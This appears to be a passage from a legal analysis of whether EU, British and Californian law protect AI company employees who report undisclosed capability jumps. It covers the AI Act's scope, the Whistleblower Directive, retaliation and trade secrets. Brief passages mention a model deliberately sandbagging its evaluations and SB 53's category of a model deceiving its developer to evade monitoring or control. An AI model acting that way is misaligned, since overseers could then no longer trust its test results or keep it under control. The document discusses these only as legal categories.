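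Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion covers work on a model, not work done with it. It protects a team that is still training a model, but if internal deployment counts as putting a system into service, the protection ends when staff start using that system. The exclusion's scope is unclear, and it is in tension with the duty to assess systemic risks from the start of pre-training. The two are probably compatible if that duty applies only to models the company later markets.

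#### Location and lifecycle

The Act's territorial limits may leave a bigger gap than its research exemption. The Act refers to use "in the Union" or supply "on the Union market", and Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret either phrase. He thinks a foreign company could come within the Act if it gave staff in its EU offices access to an internal system or sent them the system's research output. An American laboratory might try to avoid this by keeping a new model and all its output within its American offices. This would be inconvenient for a company with researchers in Paris or Dublin, but it could be worthwhile for a model the company badly wanted to keep secret.

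The Commission, however, takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle. If an internal model comes from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale in the EU, the Commission regards the two as the same model, and the duties apply regardless of how the question of internal deployment is answered. The dispute therefore mainly concerns new pre-training runs. It also matters less for models that the company soon releases. Pistillo cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

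However, a company can postpone deciding whether to release a model, and until it decides, its employees may not know which rules apply. It cannot safely avoid the Act by releasing the model to only a few customers. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure, so supplying a single customer in the EU may count as placing it on the market.

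The Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, does not seem to have resolved any of this. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans on certain sexual content and a lighter duty to train staff, among other changes. None of them alters the duties on general-purpose models or the exclusions for research. The Omnibus did extend the AI Office's supervision to certain AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. If an internal research agent counted as one, the office might be able to investigate it even while the legal status of the underlying model was disputed.

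Koivula and Koch say it is currently unclear whether an employee who reports risks that arise only from internal deployment would qualify for protection.

### Five cases

The verdicts below assume that the company has told neither the public nor the AI Office about the jump and that any compliance deadline has passed.

| Case | Verdict | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not notify the Commission of a large training run | Breach | The company never meant to put the model on the EU market |
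| A released model proves far more capable than its Model Report says, and the company does nothing | Breach | The company reassessed the risk, and only the Model Report is out of date |
| The company keeps a model for internal research only | Arguable | The research is purely scientific, or all use is outside the EU |
| Better tools cause a jump, with no new training | Arguable | The company tested the model with the tools and had good reason to think the change minor |
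| The company gives the AI Office misleading evaluation results | Breach | The company gave them informally, not in reply to a formal request |

**The training run.** This is probably the easiest breach to report, because an employee needs to know very little. Someone who knows the hardware can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time in seconds

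For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold. The employee doesn't have to find out whether the company's lawyers notified the AI Office, since the office can check its own files. The Commission can then classify the model as having systemic risk and fine the company. Officials would learn from this that a large model exists or soon will, but they would still have to ask what it can do. If the company replied that it would never sell the model, the dispute over internal deployment would begin.

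Suppose that two months after release, a company's security team discovers that a model can break into well-defended networks, a capability its Model Report had ruled out. If the original tests were sound, the discovery itself does not put the company in breach. But the company has to record the results in its documentation and reassess the risk, and a signatory of the Code also has to consider updating its Model Report. If it does none of these, it breaches Articles 53 and 55. If a signatory records the results and reassesses the risk but leaves the AI Office with the old report, it has departed from the Code and has arguably, but not clearly, breached the Act.

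The employee has to show that the company did not reassess the risk. Members of the security team would know the test results, but they might not know whether another department had made a reassessment. A dated test result and an unanswered email asking for a reassessment would make a much stronger report than the result alone.

Whether the AI Act's rules on models cover an internal research model depends on which reading of the Act is correct. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model from scratch and its engineers use it to design the company's next product. If Pistillo's argument is correct, the company has placed the model on the market and must give the AI Office the same information as for a public model. If the exemption for internal processes applies, the company has no duties under the rules on models. According to Kwon and Casper, the Code requires a Model Report only when a company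 places a model on the market, so for internal models the office receives little more than the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

The case would be clearer if the facts were slightly different. If researchers built the model only to study how neural networks work, there is no breach. If the model is an upgraded version of one already on sale in the EU, the Act applies, and skipping the risk assessment is a breach. An employee who wants to report should therefore explain where the model came from, what it is used for and who uses it, including anyone in an EU office.

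Better tools, such as a new scaffold, involve no training, so they do not trigger a notification. A different scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's best speed-up from 190 to 427 times, and Anthropic published that result. If another company had kept a similar gain secret, the Act would probably apply more clearly than it does to a new internal model, because the underlying model would already be on the market and the Commission regards it as the same model throughout its use. The Code's definition of use includes the company's own use, as Delaney and colleagues point out, and Measure 7.6 names additional tools as a possible reason for an update.

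It is harder to judge whether the gain is material. A company could fairly argue that a spectacular result on one task does not undermine its assessment of a model's risks. That argument would be harder to make if the new tools improved results across dozens of tests, or took the model past a limit in the company's own safety policy. A company that had not signed the Code would face only the general duty in Article 55, and it could dispute what that duty requires after a change of tools.

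A company that gives a false or incomplete answer to a formal request risks a fine under Article 101, even if the capability itself raises no legal problem. For example, an answer would be incomplete if the AI Office asked for a model's best results on a test and the company sent only those from its standard scaffold, when an experimental one had more than doubled them. The case would be less clear if the office had asked only for standard results. Whether an answer is incomplete therefore depends on the exact wording of the request, which few employees would see.

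Misleading statements outside a formal request are harder to classify. False figures in a Model Report or an informal meeting might show that the company had failed to assess its risks or keep accurate documentation, but according to Mondaq, the fine for misleading information about general-purpose models applies to formal requests. The breach must also be intentional or negligent. If a model deliberately underperformed in tests, which is called sandbagging, and nobody at the company suspected it, the company could send the low results in good faith and would have a good defence. If its researchers had warned that the model was sandbagging and the company sent the results without mentioning the warning, it would at least look negligent, and those researchers could prove that it knew.

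## What the Whistleblower Directive protects

The Whistleblower Directive protects many reports about hidden capability jumps, including mistaken ones, if the employee had reasonable grounds to think the company had broken the law. It does not protect an employee who reports an advance as dangerous but knows that it breaks no rule. Protection also depends on national laws, all of which have faults. The third premise of the argument, that the law protects employees who report a jump, is therefore true only for some employees.

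### What changed on 2 August 2026

The change comes from Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Recital 172, reproduced with the article in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, states that these people should be protected under EU law. Pingen noted that until August, people who used the AI Office's tool had to rely mainly on the office's promise of confidentiality.

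The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) did not weaken or delay the protection under Article 87. It amends no article between 77 and 95, and its changes to the Act's timetable do not affect Article 87. The later deadlines for high-risk systems do not affect reports about general-purpose models, because the duties on those models already apply.

National laws are a more serious problem, because a directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and an employee who loses her job normally has to sue under those. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers breaches of laws listed in its annex, among others. By the end of 2024, six later EU laws had amended the Directive, but the AI Act was not one of them. A national law that copied the annex might therefore leave out the AI Act until the national parliament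 adds it. Koivula and Koch warned of such a lag, and noted that member states had yet to build the AI Act into their whistleblower laws.

An employee caught in this gap would have two arguments. The first is that national courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as the national law's wording allows, and the meaning of Article 87 is plain. The second, which AIWI made when the tool opened, is that the AI Act is a product safety law and the Directive already covered such laws. The Directive's recitals give this some support. They tie product safety to lists of laws in another EU regulation, and under the recitals such references include later changes to the laws concerned. This second argument seems reasonable for AI inside regulated machinery, but less so for a general-purpose model offered over the internet.

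People who reported before 2 August are in a weaker position. The Commission had announced that the Directive did not yet cover AI Act reports, so they would struggle to show reasonable grounds for believing that it did, unless the facts also concerned an area it already covered, such as data protection. They could send the report again now, even if the breach dates from the spring of 2026, because the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

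### The conditions for protection

Under Articles 4 and 6 of the Directive, people qualify for protection if they meet three conditions:

1. They obtained the information in a work-related context.
2. They had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it, and that it fell within the Directive's scope.
3. They reported it inside the company or to an authority, or made it public in circumstances that the Directive allows.

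A person does not need a good motive to meet these conditions. An engineer who reports a skipped risk assessment because she dislikes her manager has the same protection as one who reports it out of concern for the public.

The Directive's scope depends partly on how Article 5 defines a breach. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU rules covered, or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of those rules. The second part covers companies that follow the wording of a rule while making it useless. For example, a company might split a large improvement to a model into small steps so that no single step seemed to require an update to its Model Report. An employee could report this even if each step was lawful.

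An employee would still need to connect the conduct to a particular rule, because Article 5 of the Directive refers to the purpose of the rules, not to the general aims of the law. The AI Act's aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and almost any alarming capability could conflict with one of them. An employee who writes that a model is dangerous and that the Act exists to prevent danger has probably not described a breach.

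The other definition, of "information on breaches", includes reasonable suspicions. It covers breaches that have happened or are "very likely to occur", and attempts to conceal a breach. An engineer who learns that her company will release a much stronger model next month and has cancelled its risk assessment can report this before the release. She could also report an instruction to delete surprising test results before the company answers the AI Office. But if she only suspects that a stronger model might one day lead the company to break the rules, the breach is not yet very likely.

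The information can also concern another organisation that a person deals with through work. This helps outside testers, who may see a model before its release. The Directive protects companies that the whistleblower owns or works for, and it lists early cancellation of a contract for services as a form of retaliation. If a tester reported a laboratory to the AI Office and the laboratory responded by ending its contract with the tester's firm, the firm could have a claim of its own. The Directive also protects people who help with a report, and colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work.

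### Reports to the AI Office

The Directive defines an external report as one made to a "competent authority", which means a national authority. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so a report to it might not qualify under this definition. But Article 6(4) gives people who report a breach to an EU institution, body, office or agency protection under the same conditions as people who report externally.

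Article 10 lets an employee go straight to the AI Office, although member states must encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the problem and there is no risk of retaliation. Direct reporting is important for capability jumps because an internal complaint could alert the company and, if few people knew about the jump, identify the employee. Someone who reports anonymously is still protected if the employer later works out who it was.

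Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which can refer a case to Brussels. They wrote before the AI Office opened its tool, and they did not explain their view in detail. One possible reason is that the Directive requires national authorities to help whistleblowers deal with other authorities. In some countries, this help includes a certificate that the person qualifies for protection, which could be useful in court. The Directive does not require the AI Office to provide anything similar.

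But a national authority may know little about frontier models and could probably do little with a report on one except pass it on. Ireland, for example, had not yet designated an authority for AI reports when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide. An employee could report to both places, but then more officials might accidentally reveal her identity.

### What an employer may not do

Article 19 bans retaliation in any form, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, lower pay, bad references, intimidation, ostracism, damage to someone's reputation on social media, and referral to a psychiatrist.

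Two other items on the list, financial loss and blacklisting, may be particularly relevant to AI companies. Staff at these companies often hold shares or options, and a company that cancelled them because of a report would probably be retaliating. Blacklisting is when companies in an industry agree, formally or informally, not to hire someone. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who loses her job at one of them has few similar employers left. But the Directive's example requires an agreement, so if each of the other laboratories separately decided not to hire her, she would find it difficult to prove blacklisting.

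The most useful protection in court is the reversed burden of proof in Article 21(5). Once an employee shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, such as dismissal, the court presumes that the employer was retaliating, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Suppose an employee reports in September and loses her job in November in a round of redundancies. She does not need direct evidence of retaliation, such as a manager's email, because the company has to justify choosing her. It might show that it closed her whole team or had drawn up the redundancy list in August, before she reported.

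Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but also harder to prove. An anonymous whistleblower may find the first step harder because she has to prove that the report was hers, so she should keep the confirmation and her access to the tool's inbox. The company could also defend itself by showing that it did not know who had reported, since retaliation must be a response to a report.

An employee who wins a retaliation case should receive full compensation for the damage. She should also be able to obtain interim relief, a temporary court order that protects her while the case continues. Member states must provide free advice on her rights and, in certain cases, legal aid, but financial support during the proceedings is optional. They must also penalise people and companies that retaliate, obstruct a report, bring abusive lawsuits against whistleblowers or reveal their identity. The Directive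 requires these penalties to be dissuasive but sets no amounts, so a country could adopt fines that are trivial for a large AI company.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Almost everything an employee might report about a hidden model is confidential. Under Article 21(2), a whistleblower who has reasonable grounds to believe a report is necessary to reveal a breach does not violate a confidentiality agreement by making it, and incurs no liability of any kind for it.

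The necessity test protects a whistleblower only for sending information she could reasonably believe was necessary to reveal the breach, so what she can safely send depends on the breach. To report a training run that the company had not notified to the Commission, she would need the approximate number of chips and the length of the run, but not the training code. To report a skipped risk assessment, she would need test results and some evidence that nobody had acted on them. She is unlikely to lose protection for sending one extra chart, but sending a copy of the model would be very difficult to justify.

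Article 21(7) similarly makes it lawful to disclose trade secrets if the whistleblower meets the Directive's conditions, and she can use the report as a defence if the company sues. This matters because an unannounced capability jump may be among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Koivula and Koch add that the disclosure must serve the public interest, but Article 21 has no separate public-interest test. If a national law has one, a company might argue that the disclosure would benefit competitors more than the public. That would be a weak argument against a report to the AI Office, because its officials do not compete with the company.

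The employee is also not liable for how she obtained the information unless she committed a "self-standing criminal offence", meaning an act that is a crime in its own right. An evaluator who opens a results page with her own password is not liable. If she broke into a colleague's account to read the same page, prosecutors could charge her under national law, even though the Directive might still protect her report. The company could also cite the break-in as a justified reason to dismiss her.

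Many cases would fall between these two. Koivula and Koch suggest that photographing a screen with a personal phone is generally safer than taking a screenshot on a work computer, which the employer might detect. Taking a photograph may violate company policy, but that is not by itself a crime. They also warn against removing or deleting files, because this could undermine an employee's protection.

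Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights that the Directive provides. This includes agreements to settle future disputes through private arbitration instead of in court. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) notes that in 2024 the American senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI with concerns that its non-disclosure agreements might hinder whistleblowing. Under the Directive, a clause that hindered whistleblowing would have no effect on a protected report. It could still frighten employees who did not know that, although a company that used it as a threat might face a penalty for obstructing reports.

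### National security and legal advice

The Directive does not affect member states' responsibility for national security, their power to protect essential security interests, or the laws on classified information. The immunity for breaking confidentiality agreements is subject to the same limits. An employee who sends the AI Office classified material could therefore face prosecution even if the material proves a breach.

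This exclusion should be narrower than it sounds for most reports about AI models. Only a state's own rules can make a document classified, so a company cannot do so by marking it "secret". A model also does not fall outside the Directive just because it could be useful to an army. Koivula and Koch note that EU courts interpret the related exception for defence procurement strictly.

The exclusion for classified information could become more important as governments take a closer interest in frontier models. Anthropic gave government organisations access to Mythos Preview before announcing it. If a European government tested such a model and classified the results, the company's employees could no longer safely report them, though they might still be able to report the company's own tests of the same capability. The government could, perhaps unintentionally, prevent employees from safely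 reporting the best evidence of a capability jump.

The Directive also leaves the protection of communications between lawyers and their clients unchanged. This is a problem because the clearest evidence of a deliberate breach might be an email in which the company's lawyers advise it to notify the Commission. An employee who has seen such an email should consult her own lawyer before including it in a report. She may be able to report the breach without the email by giving only the size of the training run.

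### Reports that are welcome but not protected

The AI Office can read any report it receives, but the Directive protects only reports about breaches. The European Commission's launch invitation could be read to include reports about a powerful new model that breaks no rule, and perhaps so could its current page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

An engineer might discover that her company's internal model can help design dangerous viruses. She knows that the company has assessed the risk, secured the model and given the AI Office everything the law requires, but she thinks the office should know more. Officials might be very interested in her report, but she does not qualify for protection because she has no reasonable grounds to believe that it concerns a breach. She therefore has neither the reversed burden of proof nor the immunity for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The company could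 dismiss and sue her, unless national law gives her more protection than the Directive does, as member states may choose to do. In practice, she would have to rely on staying anonymous.

A whistleblower might argue that the Commission's invitation to report gave her reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered her report. The argument could succeed for someone who had read only the tool's page, since ordinary employees might well assume that a public authority would not invite unprotected reports. It would be less convincing from someone who had studied the Act and found no breach. No court appears to have considered the argument. The Commission could prevent the misunderstanding by stating on the page that some reports it welcomes do not qualify for protection.

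### A reasonable mistake

An employee who wrongly but reasonably believes that a hidden jump in capabilities is unlawful is in a much better position. Suppose an evaluator finds that an internal model is far stronger than anything her company has released. Engineers use it every day to build the next product, but the company has not sent the AI Office a Model Report on it. She reads the Commission's guidelines, concludes that the Act applies because the model is essential to the product, and reports the company through the tool. Six months later, the AI Office decides that the use was purely internal, so the company had no duty to report the model. By then the company has identified her, dismissed her and threatened to sue.

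An evaluator who reports test results from an internal model, wrongly believing that the AI Act covers such models, should still be protected if the national law follows the Directive. Article 6 requires only reasonable grounds for believing that the information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. She saw the test results herself, so she had good grounds for believing they were true. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal models, so it would be hard to call her belief that it does unreasonable.

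This defence only works while the law is unclear. If the Court of Justice ruled that the Act does not cover such models, employees who reported them afterwards could not rely on it.

The result could depend on what the evaluator knew. If the company's lawyers had told her that the Act did not apply, she could still reasonably disagree, but she would need to explain why. Their opinion does not settle the question. If she had believed that the Act requires companies to announce every breakthrough, her mistake would be harder to excuse, since no such duty exists. A court might be more forgiving if she were an engineer than if she worked in compliance. If she had knowingly exaggerated the test results, she could face penalties and have to pay compensation.

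Under these rules, an employee who studies the law carefully and finds no breach may have less protection than a colleague who plausibly mistakes lawful conduct for a breach. The rules also give employees a reason to describe their concerns in legal terms. An employee who cannot name a duty that the company seems to have broken should get legal advice before reporting.

### Faults in national laws

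By April 2026, all 27 member states had passed whistleblower laws, but none fully complied with the Directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). A European Commission report had already found widespread faults in July 2024; it covered 24 of the 27 states, according to Nowers's *Conformity Check*. A&O Shearman's *European Commission Report on EU Whistleblowing Directive* lists the main problem areas as the range of breaches covered, the conditions for protection, and the measures against retaliation, especially the exemptions from liability and the penalties. A weak exemption from liability would be a serious problem for someone reporting a jump in an AI model's capabilities, because she would almost always have to disclose trade secrets.

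The Commission also found faults in the rules on who is protected. Most member states define workers and self-employed people under their own law instead of using the EU definitions, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024), so a freelance researcher at an AI company could be protected in one country and not in another. Some states also fail to protect helpers, colleagues and relatives properly, which could leave a colleague who helped write a report exposed.

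Some countries protect people against retaliation only if they first report to the institution where the wrongdoing happened, according to research by the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation, summarised in Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven*. This contradicts the Directive, and it is perhaps the worst fault for users of the AI Office's tool. In those countries, an employee who used the tool as the Commission intended could lose her protection. The research also found gaps in the burden of proof, interim relief, legal aid and compensation. According to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, a recent German court ruling limited the protection of external reports.

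An employee in one of these countries could ask the court to interpret the national law in line with the Directive, but the court can do so only if the law's wording allows it. She generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Her lawyer might argue that the AI Act is different because it is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies without national legislation. That argument looks weak, because Article 87 only refers to the Directive, which tells member states to ban retaliation but does not itself bind employers.

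The Commission has put more pressure on states that were late to transpose the Directive than on states whose laws are inadequate. It took several late states to the Court of Justice, which imposed large fines. By April 2026, the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the content of the laws.

The Directive also required the Commission to publish an evaluation by 17 December 2025, covering the effect of the national laws and whether to extend the Directive's scope. The Commission missed this deadline. Its consultation ran from 28 January to 22 April 2026, according to PwC's *Whistleblower Protection Directive*. Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* describes the evaluation as still in progress, and the Commission does not appear to have published it since.

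*Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, is based partly on visits to five countries. It warns that protecting reports only in specific areas of EU law may create legal uncertainty and discourage people from reporting. For example, an engineer may have to work out whether an internal model counts as "on the market" before she knows whether she is protected. Adding more EU laws to the Directive would not help her, because it already covers the AI Act. To protect reports about dangerous but lawful advances, legislators would have to change the definition of a breach or add new duties for companies to the AI Act.

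## Protection for staff in the EU, Britain and California

The AI Office accepts reports from anywhere in the world, but the sender's legal protection depends mainly on where they work. In the EU, the Directive protects a qualifying report to the AI Office. British law protects such a report only under extra conditions, and California's laws protect reports to American authorities but not to the AI Office. The people most likely to see a capability jump early therefore often have the least protection for reporting it to the AI Office.

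### Where the people who would know work

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Meta nearby, and Google DeepMind in London. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known EU developer, but its models have generally been weaker than the leading American ones. None of these companies appears to publish how many researchers it has in each country, so outsiders know only roughly where they work.

The American companies' EU offices seem to do mostly commercial, legal, policy and operational work, with some engineering. Paris is a partial exception, since Google and Meta have long had research groups there. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened research offices in Zurich, but Switzerland is not in the EU, so the Directive does not apply there. The Swiss parliament rejected a whistleblowing law for private companies in 2020, and compensation for abusive dismissal is normally limited to six months'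 pay, so a researcher in Zurich may have less protection than one in San Francisco.

Staff in an EU office can learn what a model can do without helping to train it. If a company opens a new model to all its engineers, an engineer in Dublin could notice a large improvement within weeks. That engineer would be less likely to learn about a better scaffold or a measured speed-up in research, because most of the few people who know about those probably work in San Francisco or London.

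The company also decides which offices get access to a new model. Keeping the model out of its EU offices would strengthen its argument that the AI Act does not apply, but would also mean that few people protected by the Directive had seen the model. A company might do this on legal advice, without intending to silence anyone.

### Employees with EU contracts

AIWI expects the Directive to protect people whose contracts come under EU law, which is a good rule of thumb. However, a company cannot avoid the Directive by choosing Californian law for the contract of someone who works in Dublin. Under Rome I, the EU regulation that determines which country's law governs a contract, employees keep the mandatory protections of the country where they habitually work, and a temporary posting does not change which country that is. An engineer who normally works in Dublin should therefore keep her Irish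 protection during three months in San Francisco, and a Californian who spends three months in Dublin probably doesn't gain it.

A whistleblower's shares may be harder to protect than her job. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it (about $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar rights. An engineer in Dublin may work for an Irish subsidiary but hold shares in the American parent, under a separate agreement. The Directive treats financial loss as a form of retaliation, but she might have to persuade an Irish court to make the subsidiary pay for shares that the parent cancelled.

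### Employees in London

Britain left the EU before member states had to pass laws under the Directive. Britain's whistleblowing rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998.

Britain's rules cover more subjects than the Directive. An employee may report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. She may also report a breach of a legal obligation under another country's law, which should include the AI Act. She must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of these things and that reporting it is in the public interest. An engineer in London might well be protected if she reports a model that can help design viruses but that her company has handled lawfully, while the Directive gives no protection for such a report.

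However, British law depends heavily on who receives the report. It most readily protects reports to the employer, to a lawyer, or to a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons". The AI Office does not appear to be on the list, and neither does the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. A report to the AI Office would therefore have to meet the same tests as a report to a journalist. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of these conditions:

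- she has already told her employer or a prescribed regulator substantially the same thing;
- she reasonably believes that her employer would retaliate if she told either of them;
- no prescribed regulator covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence if she told it.

The law drops these three conditions if the failure is exceptionally serious, but not the other tests.

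An employment tribunal would probably find a disclosure to a specialised regulator with confidentiality rules more reasonable than one to a newspaper. But the employee can't be sure of this when she sends the report. She could improve her legal position by telling her employer first, although the company would then know whom to suspect when the AI Office started asking questions.

In Britain, an employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation to a whistleblower who wins her case. If the company dismisses her, she has seven days to apply for an interim order that can keep her pay going until the hearing. Any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected report is void.

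### Employees in California

Employment in California is normally "at will", so a company can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who reports a capability jump therefore needs specific legal protection. The main one for AI is SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, enacted in September 2025. Its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

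SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify. Engineers who train a model, build a scaffold or use the model to write code probably don't, unless managing these risks is part of their job, so the rules leave out many of the people who would notice a capability jump first.

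A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. To be catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
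- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee does not have to show that the company broke a law, so a large jump in biological or hacking ability could qualify. A speed-up in the company's own research probably wouldn't, unless she could connect it to one of the three routes.

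She may also report a violation of SB 53's safety rules, which cover internal use much more clearly than the AI Act does. The rules apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their own use of their models. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

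Suppose a company gives its staff a far stronger model, finds in its own tests that the model could make a catastrophic cyberattack possible, and leaves this out of its next summary. Under California's SB 53, a safety tester could report the omission without having to establish whether the model is "on the market", which is the main difficulty under EU law. But SB 53 does not require companies to announce new capabilities either. If the company honestly concluded that the risk was small, it could comply with the law while disclosing very little about the increase in capability.

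SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list includes no foreign regulators, so SB 53 does not protect a report to the AI Office, even if it would protect the same report to the Attorney General.

Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves in place. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, called it the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, but noted that it covers only violations of law. These must be violations of US federal, state or local law, so a breach of the AI Act is not enough. The statute protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney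 General, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no American law.

Trade secret law is also a problem for anyone in California who writes to the AI Office. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing secrets in confidence to an American official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention foreign officials. An employee who sends the AI Office unpublished test results might therefore face a lawsuit as well as dismissal.

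Reporting to both authorities might not solve this. Suppose a safety tester sends the same results to the Attorney General and the AI Office, and the company dismisses her. Once she shows that her protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The company could argue that it dismissed her for sending trade secrets to a foreign authority, so her report to the AI Office might weaken the protection she gained by reporting to the Attorney General.

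If an employee in California reports only to the state's Attorney General, the EU's AI Office may never hear about it. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to pass employees' reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign authorities. An employee who wants both protection from retaliation and a European response should talk to a lawyer before sending anything.

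SB 53 offers fairly strong remedies to people who stay within its limits. A court can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and it must consider how the case might discourage other employees from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Quick relief is especially valuable to foreign staff. Ganz and Koch point out that many could lose their visas if they lost their jobs, which would make it hard to pursue a case.

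California also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. From 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year, which is more than the European Commission does for its own tool.

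### New York and other states

New York protects reports of dangers well short of a catastrophe. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors, who may report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They don't have to predict 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Ganz and Koch prefer this standard to California's, partly because it isn't limited to particular kinds of accident.

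Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception. But Ganz and Koch's guide refers to a few states with the wider standard, and Illinois adopted a similar one in 2024. New York's law helps staff in the laboratories' New York offices, but it protects external reports only if they go to American public bodies, so it doesn't cover reports to the AI Office either.

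### Contractors and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often test a model before release, so they may know more about its capabilities than most of the developer's staff. Protection for evaluators varies even more than protection for employees.

The EU protects the widest range of people, since the Directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and unpaid volunteers. Its application is less clear when a testing firm in Berlin has a contract with a Californian laboratory under Californian law. Companies have more freedom than employees to choose the law that applies to their contracts, and the laboratory might argue that a German court could not overrule that choice. The Directive would still protect an individual tester against her own employer in Berlin.

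British law protects many agency workers and contractors who do the work personally, under the same conditions as employees. But a report does not qualify for protection if making it is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act makes some disclosures by civil servants criminal. A government tester at the AI Security Institute who sent restricted results to the AI Office without permission might therefore have no protection.

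California's SB 53 covers only employees, so it does not protect outside evaluators. This is a serious gap because METR and other evaluators are based in the state. Ganz and Koch recommend extending protection to organisations that assess critical risks, and to their staff. They also recommend protecting "duty speech", or disclosures made as part of someone's normal work. Without this protection, a company could argue that a tester who reported an alarming result was only doing her job and had not blown the whistle.

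A laboratory can also punish an evaluator without dismissing anyone. Sayidali and colleagues note that companies can use their terms of service to cut off researchers' access to a model, and that independent researchers also risk lawsuits. A testing firm that loses access to one of the few frontier laboratories may lose much of its business and find it hard to prove why the laboratory stopped replying.

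### The four positions compared

The table gives the main rules for each position. The last column assumes that the report is about a breach of the AI Act.

| Position | Who is covered | What they may report | Is a breach of law needed? | Remedy | Does a report to the AI Office count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU contract | Current and former employees, applicants | Breaches of the EU laws covered, including the AI Act | Yes, or a reasonable belief in one | Full compensation and interim relief | Yes |
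| London | Employees and other workers | Breaches of legal obligations in any country, dangers to health or safety, and concealment of either | No | Uncapped compensation and interim relief | Only under extra conditions |
| California | Under SB 53, staff who manage critical safety risks; under the general statute, all employees | Under SB 53, catastrophic risks and violations of its safety rules; under the general statute, violations of American law | Not for a catastrophic risk; otherwise yes, or a reasonable belief in one | Court orders, legal fees and other remedies under state law | No |
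| Contractor or outside evaluator | Most in the EU, many in Britain, none under SB 53 | In the EU and Britain, the same as employees there | Depends on the country | In the EU, compensation can cover a cancelled contract; in California, mainly what the contract provides | Yes in the EU, possibly in Britain, no in California |

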